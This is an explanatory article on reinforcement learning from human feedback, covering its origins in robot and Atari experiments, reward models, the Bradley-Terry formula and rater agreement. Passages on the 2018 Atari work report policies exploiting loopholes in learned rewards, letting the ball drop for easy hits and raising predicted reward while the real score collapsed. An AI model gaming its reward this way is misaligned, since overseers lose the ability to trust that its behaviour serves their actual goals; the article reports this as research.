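# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: method, origins and use beyond language models

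## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Most commonly, people pick the better of two examples of the model's behaviour. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards behaviour that the second one scores highly. Most people who have heard of the method know it from ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, but researchers have also applied it to image generators, game players and robots.

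*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the method as reinforcement learning in which human feedback replaces a goal that an engineer wrote in advance. The feedback can be a choice between two options, a grade, a correction to a movement or a description in ordinary language of what went wrong. Researchers were working on the idea by 2011 under the name "preference-based reinforcement learning", and the present name arrived about ten years later, with papers on language models.

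### Goals that are easier to recognise than to write down

The method exists because a computer can only train towards a goal it can check, and for many tasks nobody knows how to state the goal precisely enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Anyone can see whether a table is clean, but there is no obvious way to write a formula that would calculate this from the robot's camera pixels and joint angles. A rough measure, such as the number of objects left on the table, is easy to write but would give full marks to a robot that sweeps the crockery onto the floor.

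The field's standard example is the backflip, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls "simple to judge but challenging to specify". OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a formula that would get a simulated robot to do one. The formula measured backward rotation, scaled up by the robot's height, the work its joints were doing and how fast it slid backwards. People can judge a backflip without measuring any of these. A helpful answer is harder still to specify. Somebody who asks why their bread did not rise can tell which of two replies was more useful, but would struggle to name a quantity that the better reply had more of.

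### Policy, action and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. In this example, the state is the room's current temperature, and the action is turning the heater on or off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward measures how good the result of an action was. The thermostat gets 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if it is not.

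The thermostat's first policy is close to random, so the heater turns on and off regardless of the temperature, and the room swings between hot and cold. Some of these random actions happen to bring reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy to take them more often in the same circumstances. After many rounds, the policy settles on a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70 degrees, even though no one specified the right action for a room at 65.

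This is difficult for two reasons. Rewards can arrive late, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier action produced them. A cold room takes a while to warm up, for example, so the reward for switching on the heater may come several steps after the decision. The learner also has to spend some time trying actions it has no reason to favour yet, because it cannot otherwise find out whether they lead to reward.

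A policy can be a two-line rule or a very large neural network. A network takes in the state, perhaps a camera image, and returns a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities. Whatever form the policy takes, the designer expresses the goal only through the reward. The thermostat's reward takes one line to write, but writing the reward is nearly all the difficulty in the backflip task.

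### What supervised learning and imitation ask of people

Supervised learning is one way to train a model without a reward. People supply examples with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal in each, and training adjusts the model until its answers match. This works very well when a right answer exists and somebody can write it down. To train a robot this way, a person would have to supply the correct force for every joint at every instant, in every position the robot might get into.

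Imitation learning avoids some of that by recording an expert as they drive a car or steer a robot arm. The recording pairs each situation with what the expert did, and the model learns to do the same. People no longer label anything by hand, but someone must be able to perform the task. Christiano and colleagues point to robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which a person can hardly operate. A recording also covers only the situations the expert got into, so a careful driver who never leaves the road provides no examples of how to get back onto it.

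A related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, uses an expert's demonstrations to work out what reward the expert seems to be pursuing, then trains a policy on that reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the same demonstration usually fits many rewards, and that the trained system struggles to do better than the person it learned from. They add that people often fail to demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

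Comparisons require less skill than demonstrations, because the person only has to tell better from worse. Most people cannot do a backflip, but almost all of them can say which of two attempts came closer to one. The attempts being compared do not have to be good. Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a model on demonstrations first and then refining it with comparisons, which is the usual practice with language models.

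### The loop

Take the backflip again, with a simulated robot and a policy that starts from nothing.

The policy first has to produce some behaviour, which is initially twitching and falling over. The software records this behaviour and extracts short clips.

Next, a person compares the clips. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a set-up in which the person sees two clips side by side, each a second or two long, and chooses one of four answers: left is better, right is better, a tie, or can't tell. The person does not need to know programming or robotics. In the early rounds neither clip shows anything like a backflip, so the person picks the one in which the robot at least tips over backwards.

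These choices become training data for a second network, the reward model, which gives each clip of behaviour a single score. Training adjusts the model so that the clips people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. This step is ordinary supervised learning, with people's choices as the right answers. Once trained, the reward model can score clips that nobody has looked at.

After that, reinforcement learning proceeds much as it did for the thermostat, except that the reward comes from the reward model instead of a line of code. The policy tries actions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

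These steps then repeat. A better policy does things the earlier one never did, such as half-rotations and bad landings, and the old comparisons are a poor guide to those. So people compare some of the new clips, the reward model trains on the larger set of comparisons, and the policy trains on the improved scores. The software can save people effort by choosing which pairs to show them. OpenAI's version chooses the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is least certain.

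The main reason to use a reward model, rather than have a person give the rewards directly, is cost. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person score all of it. A reward model learns from a small number of human judgements and can then score much more behaviour. It also separates learning what the goal is from learning how to reach it, which Leike and colleagues emphasise. A developer can check the reward model on its own, or change the reinforcement learning algorithm without collecting the judgements again.

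The stages can run at the same time, as they all did in the 2017 robot and game experiments, where raters received clips while the policy was still training. Developers of language models more often finish one stage before starting the next.

### Language models as policies

A language model is a network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the long first stage of building the model, developers run the network over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it at each position to make the token that came next more probable. This is supervised learning, but nobody has to label the data because the next token in the text is the correct answer. To write something, a program draws one token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

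A pretrained model continues the text it is given, and the continuation may or may not be a reply. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly answered George W. Bush, but then continued, as many web pages do, with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, where RLHF is used, gave two sentences on Bush and the dates of his presidency, then stopped.

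*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) applied reinforcement learning to text generation by treating the choice of each next word as an action and giving a reward once, when the text was finished. The reward was an automatic measure of overlap with a reference text, with no human judgement, but the same scheme works with a reward model's score. Reinforcement learning fits language models closely because they are already policies, in the same sense as the thermostat's. A model's state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and it returns a probability for each possible next word.

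The thermostat analogy is loose in one respect, because switching on a heater changes the temperature the thermostat measures next, whereas in the standard set-up a reply doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a prepared list. Lambert therefore treats the whole reply as a single action with a single reward. The two descriptions are compatible because people judge the reply as a whole, and training then changes the probabilities of its tokens.

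Pretraining makes reinforcement learning from human feedback feasible for language models. Ranzato and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more, which allows at least 10^40 possible ten-word strings. A policy that started at random, as the thermostat's did, would produce gibberish almost indefinitely, and a person comparing two lines of gibberish has no basis for choosing between them. A pretrained model can write sentences from the start, but it has a form of the careful driver's problem. In pretraining, the network only continues text that people wrote, whereas in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, so errors can build up. Reinforcement learning trains the network on its own output.

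Developers usually first put the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further on examples of the wanted kind of answer. They then train a reward model and use it for reinforcement learning. Lambert calls this sequence the canonical recipe and credits it to InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022.

### Generative and non-generative models

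Here, a generative model is one from which a user can sample outputs that people can read, see or hear, such as a chatbot or an image generator. A non-generative model instead returns a label such as "spam", a score, a predicted representation, or an embedding (a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input). The reward model in RLHF is non-generative because it returns only a score. Meta also describes V-JEPA as non-generative, since this video model predicts an abstract representation of the hidden parts of a clip rather than their pixels.

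Policies that control robots or play games fall somewhere between the two. Such a policy samples each action from a probability distribution, but the actions are joint forces or joystick movements, and a rater could make no sense of a written list of them. Raters instead judge the policy by watching what its actions bring about. In an Atari clip, for example, they see the images the game produces in response to the policy's moves.

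RLHF can train systems that don't generate text or images. Although it is best known for training chatbots, it started with policies that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. The method needs behaviour that varies, so that there are two examples to compare, and a way for a person to see enough of that behaviour to prefer one of them. A rater can read a written reply or watch a video of a robot's movements, but it is much less clear what they would look at to judge an embedding. Nobody can form a preference between two lists of a thousand numbers, so the rater would have to judge what happens when another system uses them, such as the search results they produce or the movements of a machine that plans with them.

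## How it began: teaching robots and game players by comparison

Most of the ingredients of RLHF existed by 2012. Researchers had trained programs on a person's approval and had inferred rewards from demonstrations and rankings, but the problems were small, and a computer program often stood in for the human judge. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human raters and deep neural networks to teach much more complicated behaviour than anyone had taught from human feedback before.

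### Demonstrations, approval and rankings

Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In later versions, designers listed a few features that might matter, such as a car's average speed and how often it left the road, and the algorithm estimated how much weight the expert gave to each. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag objected that an expert's demonstrations are rarely optimal, especially when the expert and the robot have different bodies and senses. They were thinking of swarms of small robots, where it is hard to demonstrate one robot's part and usually nobody knows what each robot should do for the swarm to succeed.

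*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a framework for training a program without demonstrations. A trainer watches the program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A model learns to predict how the trainer will respond to each possible action, and the program takes the action with the most favorable predicted response. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines. Of the other learning programs Knox and Stone looked at, only one came close by then, with about 42 lines. Its designers had rejected it because it got worse again by the fifth game. At least a quarter of the TAMER trainers did not know how to program.

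Feedback was harder to match to the right action in faster tasks. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a steep hill. The program chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, which is faster than anyone can react, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

TAMER's main limitation is that it pursues only immediate approval. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered an action's long-term effects, so the program never had to plan for them. This makes learning fast but leaves the hard part of the task to the trainer. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program further. The best automatic methods, after thousands of games, cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Still,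 the trainer's skill doesn't strictly limit the program's. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 version of TAMER with a deep network that outperformed its own trainers.

Akrour and colleagues replaced approval with ranking. Their robot carries out a policy, and an expert judges whether it did better or worse than on earlier attempts. An algorithm fits a score to these rankings, and the robot uses that score to filter out bad policies and find a promising one to show the expert next. In a simulated maze, this filtering let the robot reach the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate directly. The same three researchers followed this with *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), which chose more carefully what to show the expert. It matched inverse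 reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings on two small problems, Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment.

The "expert" in all these experiments was a formula that ranked entire runs, which in the maze lasted 2,000 steps. A person would have had to watch each run in full. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed showing pairs of short clips that started from the same situation. Their program also chose its questions, for example by looking for situations in which two policies that fitted the answers so far would behave very differently. In Mountain Car, the program learned as much from 50 questions chosen by its most selective rule as from more than 500 random ones. But Wilson and colleagues again used an automated expert, wrote the policy's input features by hand for each task, and needed a simulator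 that could start from any situation.

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), the German group of Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues started from the observation that numerical feedback is often hard to obtain. An algorithm they had published a year earlier tries each available action, follows the current policy to the end, and ranks the actions by the results. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that this earlier algorithm never consulted an expert and needed to know the reward to rank the actions.

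### The 2017 system

Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips and the learned score, but used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. They also dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same situation. A rater might therefore see one robot that was already falling and another that was running well, and would have to judge only what happened next.

The team trained the policy, collected comparisons and trained the reward model all at the same time, so the reward changed while the policy was still learning to maximize it. They therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research.

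Raters had four possible answers. If they preferred either clip, that clip got full credit in training. If they called a tie, the reward model was trained to give the two clips equal scores. If they could not compare the clips, the software discarded the pair. The reward model scored each moment of a clip and added up the scores. The Bradley-Terry model then converted the difference between the two totals into the probability that the rater would pick one clip over the other.

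The system used several reward models, usually three. Each was trained on a different random sample of the raters' answers, and the policy's reward was the average of their scores. The software also used the models to choose which pairs of clips to send to raters. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the rater's choice, and sent the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

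Raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better, such as pressing the wrong arrow key when one robot is running and the other is lying on its back. The basic formula gives such an answer almost no probability, so a few slips could badly distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

The team also had to make sure that only the comparisons revealed the goal. Atari games display the score, so the team blacked out that part of the screen. The standard robot simulations stop when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad, so the team removed that stopping rule too.

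Most of the raters were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Those rating Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the player had got into its situation. They took three to five seconds over a typical pair, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

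### Robots and Atari games

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward, so the team could compare policies trained on human answers, on simulated answers that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward. The team hid the reward from the policies trained on answers and used it to measure how well all the policies had learned.

Eight of the tasks involved simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also credited behaviour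 that usually comes before success.

On the ant task, training on people's answers worked clearly better than training on simulated ones. The raters had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The official reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. These comparisons are rough, since each human result comes from a single training run and the others are averages of five. One of the researchers did the rating for two of the eight tasks.

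Atari games were harder. The team tested seven, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Agents trained on simulated answers came close to those trained on the true reward in *BeamRider* and *Pong*, and eventually in *Seaquest* and *Qbert*. They never matched them in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, though they still improved a great deal. Human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. The researchers blamed mistakes, disagreements between contractors and the uneven pace at which they worked.

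The clear failure was *Qbert*, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours. The policy trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. When the answers were simulated, the same system did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, so the human raters probably had trouble making out what was happening. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to judge.

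Human raters had the advantage in *Enduro*, a racing game that awards points for overtaking other cars. A policy that steers at random hardly ever overtakes anything, so the true score gave the algorithm almost nothing to learn from. The raters tended to prefer clips in which the car was making progress towards passing another, so the policy could improve long before it scored. It ended up playing better than the policy trained on the true score with the same algorithm. The advantage depended on the algorithm, though. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a different one, DQN, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and simulated answers alone brought the score to about 1,600, compared with zero in the 2017 experiments.

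This took little human attention relative to the amount of play. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 steps, about half of 1% of a 50-million-step training run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for the raters, assuming roughly five hours at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would gain little, since computing already cost nearly as much as the raters.

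### Behaviour without a score

The method was meant to teach behaviors for which no reward function existed. The hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and immediately do another. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, which was less time than the researchers had spent writing a formula for a backflip. Another robot, the half-cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.

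In *Enduro*, the team trained a policy to drive level with the other cars, which the game does not reward. After about 1,300 comparisons, the policy stayed alongside them much of the time, although changes in the background scenery disrupted this behaviour. The evidence for these three behaviours is weaker than for the standard tasks because the researchers did the rating themselves and, with no true reward to measure against, could only judge from videos whether the policy had done what they wanted.

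### Taking the system apart

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, to find out which parts of their method mattered. In these experiments they used simulated answers, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

In one revealing test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, before the policy had learned anything. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced a policy that was good at returning the ball but didn't try to win the point, so the same sequence of shots repeated endlessly. An untrained player misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early clips had probably taught the reward model that missing is bad but given it few examples of winning. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips did not cover, and no one gave further feedback to correct it. The researchers concluded that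 people generally need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

In another test, on the robot tasks only, the team replaced the clips with single frames, and the system needed many more comparisons to reach the same results. A longer clip gives the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to the length of the clip, so the team chose the shortest length at which it did.

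The researchers also tested whether comparisons worked better than scores. They had chosen comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In this test, a simulated rater gave each clip its exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact numbers were hard to predict. On Atari, where the software kept little more than whether each reward was positive or negative, neither approach was consistently better.

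Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful. On some tasks it did worse than picking clips at random, and Christiano and colleagues called their measure of uncertainty crude. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from choosing by disagreement and went back to random selection, which also made the reward model quicker to update. The tenfold saving that Wilson and colleagues had found in Mountain Car did not carry over to these larger problems.

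### Adding demonstrations

The 2017 method starts from a policy that acts at random, and in some games random play never reaches anything interesting. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to explore a series of dangerous rooms and may go a long time without scoring. If every clip shows the same aimless wandering, the rater has nothing useful to choose between. Comparisons are also a slow way to give feedback, because each answer carries about one bit and a rater provides only a few hundred answers an hour.

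Ibarz and colleagues, whose team included several of the 2017 researchers, dealt with both problems by starting from demonstrations. An expert game tester had recorded a few episodes of each of nine Atari games. The policy first learned to imitate these recordings, then improved using up to 6,800 comparisons. In some experiments, the software also generated extra comparisons by pairing a clip from the expert with one from the policy and marking the expert's as better.

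Comparisons alone produced no progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*, another game that depends on exploration. Demonstrations got the policy started on both, and across the games they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The most notable exception was *Private Eye*, where comparisons made the imitating policy much worse unless the software added automatic comparisons. Demonstrations hurt performance in *Enduro*, where the expert was not very good and the policy soon did better without them.

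The paper reports "superhuman" results in *Pong* and *Enduro*, meaning that the policy beat the person who recorded the demonstrations. That person lost at *Pong* by eight points on average. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the policy scored about 3,000 and the expert about 33,000. Recordings are also hard to obtain for many tasks. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a later method, PEBBLE, that does not need them. It first trains the policy to visit as many different situations as it can, so that the first clips a rater sees show some variety.

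Most of the 2018 experiments used simulated answers, and those with real people went less well. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, contractors put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points. The reward model learned this preference so strongly that letting the ball drop sometimes earned more reward, because the restart offered an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raters marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the policy became passive. To encourage exploration, raters also favoured clips in which the character seemed to be heading somewhere promising, but this tended to trap the policy in repetitive movements. The same kind of help had worked well for the ant and in *Enduro*, but when raters reward progress towards a goal, they also teach the policy their guess about how to reach it.

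Raters' mistakes caused some of the poor results. Between 5% and 10% of the human answers were wrong, which made little difference in most games but greatly reduced performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Lee and colleagues later tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on simulated robots, with raters who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Both methods often did poorly, even though they had learned well from error-free answers.

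Ibarz and colleagues also returned to the question raised by the endless *Pong* rally. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new policies on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than continuing to update the reward model in any game, and it went much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The new policies found loopholes, and the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, the raters could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation. They concluded that keeping a person in the loop was an effective defence in Atari. In most of their experiments, however, the comparisons were generated from the game's own score, which is a more reliable way to identify a worthless trick than having a contractor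 watch a clip of less than two seconds.

This kind of failure was one of the reasons for the research. Christiano and colleagues wrote that recent worries about AI systems whose objectives do not match human values stemmed from the gap between hand-written rewards and what people want. They thought that being able to tell such systems what we want would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". Their long-term aim was to make learning from human preferences no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

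## Turning human comparisons into a reward model

In language-model training, the reward model scores written replies instead of clips. The policy learns from these scores rather than directly from people's choices, so errors in the scores can produce recurring faults in the finished model's replies.

### What raters compare

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's reply.

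The comparison records the choice but not the reason for it. GPT-4's reply was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a reward model trained on many pairs like this one could learn to favour any of those qualities. Kaufmann and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, since reward models often learn what correlates with people's approval instead of what causes it.

Raters usually work from detailed instructions. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors had to work out what each prompt's writer wanted, skip prompts that were too unclear, and rank several replies from best to worst. They could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

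The contractors also marked replies from 1 to 7 when they evaluated the finished models, but the reward model learned only from rankings. Marks depend partly on how strict the rater is, so a strict rater's 5 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 6. Strictness makes no difference when one person compares two replies. Comparisons also suit qualities such as tone and politeness, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, have no single correct answer that a rater could write down as an example.

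### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that 73% will prefer A, and a gap of two points raises this to 88%.

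Training looks for scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction turned out. For one comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A one point higher than B, it gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is then −log(0.73), or 0.31, if the rater picks A, and −log(0.27), or 1.31, if the rater picks B.

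| A's score minus B's | Predicted chance of choosing A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Widening the gap between two replies' scores lowers the loss when the rater prefers the higher-scored reply and raises it when the rater prefers the other. Suppose 100 people compare the same two replies and 73 of them pick A. The average loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.58 if A scores one point higher and 0.67 if A scores two points higher, so training settles on a gap of about one. The gap therefore reflects how often people choose A, which isn't quite the same as how much better they think it is.

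The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the prediction or the loss. Scores of 103 and 102, for example, give the same results as scores of 3 and 2. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can therefore reveal differences between scores but not their absolute level. Since raters compare replies to the same prompt, a developer could add a different constant for each prompt without affecting the loss. If a poem scores 5 and a recipe written for a different prompt scores 3, that is therefore weak evidence that the poem is better.

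Reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards, so developers have to choose a zero point for the scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that replies written by their contractors averaged zero.

### A language model that returns one number

A reward model must be able to interpret a reply to score it, so developers usually build one from a language model. A language model represents the text it has processed so far as an embedding, which in Meta's Llama 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The final layer converts the embedding into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

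The developer replaces this final layer with one that returns a single number. The new layer multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The network processes the prompt and reply together, and the new layer typically uses the embedding at the end of the text, after the network has processed all of it. In practice, training adjusts the rest of the network as well as the new layer. If it changed only the new layer's weights, it would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the difference between two embeddings.

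Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a version of GPT-3 that had already had supervised fine-tuning. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because it saved a lot of computing and training a full-size reward model was sometimes unstable.

After this change, the network no longer produces next-word probabilities, so it cannot write text. The reward model is therefore non-generative, even though it began as a language model and may be used only to train another one.

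### Ranking several replies at once

Reading a prompt takes time, and having the rater judge more than two replies makes better use of that time. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine replies at once. A ranking compares every pair of replies, so ranking four gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

Those 36 pairs are much less informative than 36 separate comparisons, because they come from one person's judgement of replies to one prompt and each reply appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, training adjusted the model to the same reply up to eight times. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, adapting to those particular replies at the expense of its accuracy on new ones.

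The solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and average their losses, so that together they led to one adjustment. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on new comparisons. It also saved computing, because the network scored each of the nine replies only once and the program calculated all 36 gaps from those scores.

### How often raters and reward models agree

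When InstructGPT's raters compared the same pair of replies, any two of them chose the same one 72.6% of the time on average. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI project had agreed 73% of the time when comparing summaries.

To test the reward model, the team divided the raters into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. The small drop suggests that the model had mostly learned preferences the raters shared, although all had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

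No model could have reached 100% accuracy, because even one that always predicted the majority's choice would be wrong about every rater in the minority. If raters answer independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% means the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 84% if every pair is equally contested, and 73% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The InstructGPT reward model, at 72%, may therefore have been almost as good as possible or more than ten points short. It would be hard to tell which from its data, because the team saved money by having only one person judge most comparisons.

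Newer tests avoid this difficulty by using questions with answers that can be checked. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best of more than 100 models scored 84.1% overall. It scored 98.4% at telling relevant replies from irrelevant ones and 96.7% on safety questions, but 77.6% in mathematics. On prompts with a precise instruction, such as to answer without using the letter u, it scored 66.3%, although a short program could check most of these. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) applied most of the test to language models acting as judges.

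Higher accuracy doesn't always produce a better policy. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, reported that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that their own test was a good guide when a program generated 16 replies and kept the one with the highest score. For reinforcement learning, the test identified bad reward models but couldn't separate decent ones from very good ones. It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy had been built from the same original model.

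### What the formula assumes about people

Comparing clips by their total reward, as Christiano and colleagues did, assumes that people prefer the clip in which more good things happen. Bradley Knox, one of TAMER's two creators, and others have proposed that people judge the decisions instead. Their regret model scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available at the time. For example, one chess player might be losing badly but find the best move, while another is winning easily but carelessly gives away a rook. A formula based on regret ranks the losing player's clip higher, whereas one based on outcomes ranks the careless player's clip higher because that player is still in the better position.

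A 2024 algorithm called contrastive preference learning uses the regret model. It trains the policy's action probabilities directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

For single replies from a chatbot, the two assumptions lead to the same predictions. The regret for a reply is the best possible score for that prompt minus the reply's score. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the best possible score is the same for both and cancels out. The choice between the assumptions matters when a system takes many steps and a rater sees only some of them, as with robots and games.

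Neither formula accounts for raters' beliefs about the system they are judging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the short road. If its driving is actually mediocre, training on that preference could cause it to drive off the cliff.

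They tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices by showing some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, all of them legal. Those who had watched the crashes favoured caution more (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. The analysis covered only 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. But everyone saw the same clips, so a formula based only on what happens in them can't explain the difference.

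In a separate simulation with artificial raters, agents had to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs, and some of them made random moves. The agents usually did best when the rater was right about how often they moved at random. Raters who assumed the agent was perfect taught unreliable agents to walk beside the cliffs, and those agents often fell off. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical, unselected examples of what the policy currently does before asking for their preferences.

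A further assumption is that one score per reply is enough for everyone. Suppose 73 out of 100 people prefer a blunt answer and 27 prefer a gentle one. The reward model learns a gap of one point in favour of bluntness. It would learn the same gap if all 100 people slightly preferred the blunt answer and each chose it 73% of the time. A policy trained to get the highest score would be blunt with everyone, which suits all 100 people in the second case but not the 27 in the first who prefer a gentle answer.

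Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group whose views might deserve more weight. Their own raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and followed instructions that OpenAI had written. The team suggested training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences, but thought it impossible to satisfy everyone at once. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues distinguish problems that better practice could solve from limits of the method itself. They count differing preferences among the limits, because no single reward function can represent a society whose members want different things.

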